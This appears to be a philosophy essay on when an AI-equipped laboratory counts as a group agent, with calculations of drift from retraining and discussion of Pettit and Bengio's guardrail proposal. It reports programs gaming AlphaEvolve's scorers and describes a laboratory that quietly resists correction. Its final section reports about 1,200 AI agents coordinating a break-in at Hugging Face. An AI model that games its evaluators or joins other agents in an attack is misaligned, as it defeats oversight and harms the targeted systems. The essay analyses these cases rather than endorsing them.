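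Bengio and colleagues put most of their safeguards inside the tool, but a laboratory can supply what the tool lacks. Suppose the staff ask a Scientist AI every Monday which experiment is most likely to lead to a new antibiotic. They run the experiment, add the result to the data and ask again the next week. Each answer is only an estimate, but the laboratory now has a goal, a model of the world and a way to act on both. A non-agentic tool can therefore be part of an agent, though this need not be a problem, since the staff might have been a group agent before they bought the tool.

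Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates how likely an AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high. This reverses the arrangement in the laboratory, because the agent proposes and the tool selects. Someone still has to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept, so the tool applies someone else's goal.

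### One laboratory, three designs

Imagine a laboratory looking for a new antibiotic. Its AI tool proposes 1,000 molecules a month, and the laboratory can afford to make and test 20 of them.

In the simplest design, one scientist picks the 20, and she is the agent. The tool contains a lot of information about chemistry, but the laboratory acts only on what she accepts, so its working beliefs are in her head and her notebook. She also sets the goal. If the director wants antifungal drugs instead, he has to persuade or replace her, but the tool is no obstacle. The tool's results may change her mind about what to look for, as AlphaEvolve's did for the mathematicians, but so could a surprising experiment.

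But if she approves the tool's top 20 every month without reading the list, the ranking determines what gets selected. The goal then depends on whoever wrote the ranking rule, who may have written it for a different laboratory.

Now suppose a committee picks the molecules by a written criterion, keeping those that kill resistant bacteria at no more than a tenth of the dose that harms human cells. The committee also records its reasons. In March, it notes that one family of molecules damages the liver. In June, after two members have left, it rejects a related molecule because of that note. The record guides what the laboratory does, as a representation should. The goal is in the criterion and the committee's rules for amending it, so a director who wants antifungal drugs has to get the criterion amended. Once he has, the chemists start making different molecules, whatever they think of the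 change.

This laboratory is probably a group agent, for much the same reasons as a company with a working board. It would still be one if junior chemists, rather than the tool, proposed the molecules. The tool gives the committee more molecules to choose from but doesn't change who decides.

In the last design, the committee's choices also change the laboratory. Every three months, technicians retrain the tool on the molecules the committee has kept. The teams that worked on those molecules get more money and fill any vacancies on the committee. The laboratory's beliefs are now partly in the tool's trained parameters, which nobody can read the way they would read minutes. The written criterion no longer determines what the laboratory looks for, though its wording may be the same as before.

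Suppose half the tool's proposals belong to family A and half to family B, and the committee is 1.5 times as likely to keep an A as a B. Each retraining makes the proposals match the mix the committee just kept, so it multiplies the odds of an A by 1.5. The share of A's rises from 50% to 60%, then 69%, then 77%, and reaches about 98% after ten rounds.

The director asks for B's, and the committee becomes 1.5 times as likely to keep a B as an A. In the next round, more than 97% of the molecules it keeps are still A's, because it has hardly any B's to choose from. It needs ten rounds, or two and a half years, to get back to an even mix. If nobody had retrained the tool, B's would have made up 60% of the committee's choices in the first round.

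The committee's membership can drift too. Suppose six of its ten members favour A and the majority always wins. Whenever a randomly chosen member leaves, a team that works on A fills the seat. Even if nobody changes their mind, it takes an average of 10/4 + 10/3 + 10/2 + 10/1, or about 21, replacements before everyone on the committee favours A.

The laboratory has become hard to correct, but neither calculation depends on anyone, or the laboratory itself, trying to prevent that. It may just have inertia. Keeping a copy of the original tool would let the technicians undo ten rounds of retraining in an afternoon, and letting outsiders fill some of the vacancies would slow the drift on the committee.

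### Four trials

An observer could find out where the goal is by changing one part of the laboratory at a time. The table gives the most likely results for each design.

| Trial | One scientist | Committee with a record | Choices that reshape the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the selectors | The work follows the new scientist's aims. | New members apply the same criterion and consult the record. | New members choose from proposals that reflect their predecessors' taste. |
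| Replace the tools | The proposals get better or worse, but the aim stays the same. | The same, as long as the committee keeps its criterion and record. | The old pattern weakens unless people train the new tools on past choices. |
| Change the evidence | She reconsiders if she hears about it. | The committee reopens the decisions that relied on the old evidence. | The committee may reconsider while the tool keeps proposing similar molecules. |
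| Withdraw the goal | She stops, or keeps going for reasons of her own. | The committee adopts a new criterion or objects through its usual procedure. | The old pattern may continue for years without anyone defending it. |

When replacing the selectors, the observer should give some of the new ones proposals from the original tool. If they choose B's from the original tool's proposals and A's from the retrained tool's, the original tool was limiting their options. If they choose A's from both, the record, the criterion or their colleagues are influencing them. Replacing everyone at once also helps, since members who leave one at a time can teach their successors unwritten habits.

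Researchers have already partly tried replacing the tools. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that FunSearch's results were not very sensitive to which language model it used. On one fairly simple problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that cost 15 to 30 times less per unit of text. The cheaper model needed about twice as many attempts but still beat the best published result at a lower total cost. On a harder problem, it couldn't find the most elaborate solutions. Changing the model therefore affected how well the system searched but not what it searched for. We should expect this when the user sets the goal, but none of these experiments used a tool that had been retrained on past choices.

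Finding a fault in a test is a natural way to change the evidence. Suppose the laboratory discovers that contamination made 8 of its 40 most promising molecules look safer than they are. A committee that uses its record as a set of beliefs will reopen those 8 cases and any later decisions that relied on them, and leave the rest alone. If it reopens nothing, it is using the record only as an archive.

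Withdrawing the goal is the hardest trial to interpret, because a laboratory can carry on for several reasons. In the reshaped laboratory, the old pattern should fade at about the rate the calculation predicts. A slower fade would be more worrying if it happened because different parts of the laboratory kept finding ways to preserve the pattern. For example, the grants office might describe antibiotic research as antifungal research while the technicians quietly kept the old training data. If this continued with new staff who had nothing to gain from it, the laboratory would be resisting correction rather than just changing slowly.

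### Whether fixed tools can add agency

Jørgensen and colleagues state in Proposition 16, roughly, that parts whose rules never change can't together make up a non-trivial agent. It seems to follow that fixed tools add no agency to a laboratory and any agency must come from something that adapts, as the selectors do.

FunSearch's language model is an example of a fixed part. For a given prompt, its chance of writing any particular program doesn't depend on what the scorer measures. When the user changes the scorer, the model writes different programs only because it gets different prompts.

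The proposition doesn't settle whether a laboratory with human selectors is an agent, but it does imply that the committee and its tools together could not be a non-trivial agent if the members applied their criterion to the letter and never amended it. Their rule would then be as fixed as a computer scorer's. So it matters that the members can notice when the criterion has stopped serving its purpose, as the mathematicians did when programs fooled their scorers.

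Whether a tool is fixed also depends on more than its language model. *AgentDiscover* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve, in which the model only proposes candidates inside a loop designed by people, with newer systems that hand over more of the search. In one of these, an agent reads every earlier attempt with its score and decides what to change next, without a fixed selection rule. AgentDiscover's own agent can write tools and run experiments before it submits a candidate, and an optional second agent turns past sessions into skills for later ones. One could treat the stored skills as inputs to a fixed rule or as changes to the rule. A laboratory that buys such a system can't assume the proposition covers the system just because nobody is retraining the model.

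### Pettit's argument with fewer people

Pettit's argument for requiring commitments from human groups assumes that their members have minds of their own, which is true of the people on the committee but not of its tools.

Suppose that software drives all the cars in Pettit's example of traffic blocking an ambulance, and its developers have accidentally trained it to close gaps in front of large vehicles. The cars would block the ambulance whoever was inside them, and we could explain this without appealing to any commitments. We would have to judge the traffic as Pettit judges a robot, by checking how well it copes with changes.

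The reshaped laboratory falls between the drivers and the software. Everyone on the committee may sincerely want B's while the laboratory keeps producing A's because its tool was retrained. Pettit's two options, the members' attitudes and a commitment to A's, leave out this explanation. His argument therefore gets weaker as tools take over more of the work, and evidence that doesn't involve promises should count for more.

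It doesn't follow that the laboratory is an agent. Pettit could reasonably ask whether the people who designed the retraining explain the pattern, since a system that carries out its designers' plan may be their instrument. Their aims probably don't explain it here, because the technicians wanted a tool that proposed better antibiotics and had no opinion about A's. But even if no person's aims explain the pattern, it could still result from selection that has no aim at all.

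### Selection without an agent

Selection can produce things that look designed for a purpose even when nothing has that purpose. Bacteria in a dish with a little antibiotic may become resistant over several weeks, because the ones that happen to survive leave descendants. Markets can similarly fill with firms that look like skilled profit-seekers. On this view, the laboratory merely appears to pursue A's, because its choices affect its later options.

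The programs that fooled AlphaEvolve's scorers support this view. If one program in 10,000 happens to exploit a gap in the scoring, the system will keep it for its high score and produce more like it. The variety of programs and the rule for keeping them are enough to explain the apparent cunning, so no program needed to intend to cheat.

Unlike a selector, an agent can use information about options that nobody has tried. Bacteria in a dish can't prepare for a change of antibiotic, and the population adapts only after the new drug has killed some of them. A committee that hears that hospitals will soon stop using injections can start looking for drugs that work as pills before it has tested any, because it represents the future and not just the results of past trials.

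This difference is less clear for language models than for bacteria, because the models' proposals are not random. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to remove as many points as possible from a grid of q² points while preserving a certain property. Without a hint, it found ways to remove a number of points that grew roughly as q log q. They then ran it again with a one-sentence hint that removing about q^1.5 points was possible, which is far more when q is large. The hint changed what the model proposed before any new program had been scored, and AlphaEvolve immediately began to find much better solutions and eventually reached that figure.

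AlphaEvolve can therefore use information in a way that bacteria can't. But people decided that the hint was relevant and supplied it; the system didn't look for it. This suggests a second difference, in how a system responds when somebody blocks selection itself. If a user ends a run, nothing in AlphaEvolve tries to start another. If a funder cancels the committee's testing budget, the committee may apply for money elsewhere, borrow another laboratory's equipment or appeal. It has a reason to do so because testing serves its goal.

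The reshaped laboratory would count as more than a selection process if it passed both tests in pursuit of something its selectors and designers didn't want. The drift towards A's passes neither test. If the technicians stopped retraining the tool, its proposals would stop drifting, and nothing in the calculation would restart the drift. The laboratory may still be an agent because of its committee, with goals set out in the criterion, but the preference for A's would then be more like a bad habit than one of its goals.

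### When the parts are agents

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 present the opposite problem, because they could each pursue goals but nobody had organised them into a group. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that the roughly 1,200 agents were running separately. METR's investigation with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that they still exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 60 each on average.

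Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, thinks the agents formed something real at the level of the group. They developed conventions and assigned one another work, and these arrangements survived when particular agents stopped running, much as a committee's do when its members are replaced. But Grinbaum concludes that the result was "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". The group's membership kept changing, and it had no unified procedure for making decisions.

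Without such a procedure, there may be no fact about what the group decided when its members did different things. If a committee votes for a molecule and two of its chemists refuse to make it, the chemists are defying the committee. We can't say that the 500 or so agents that didn't join the attack were defying their group, because nothing had settled whether the group would attack. The counts show how many agents coordinated, but a group of 1,200 capable agents can have a weaker claim to group agency than a committee of seven people that uses a simple tool and keeps good minutes.
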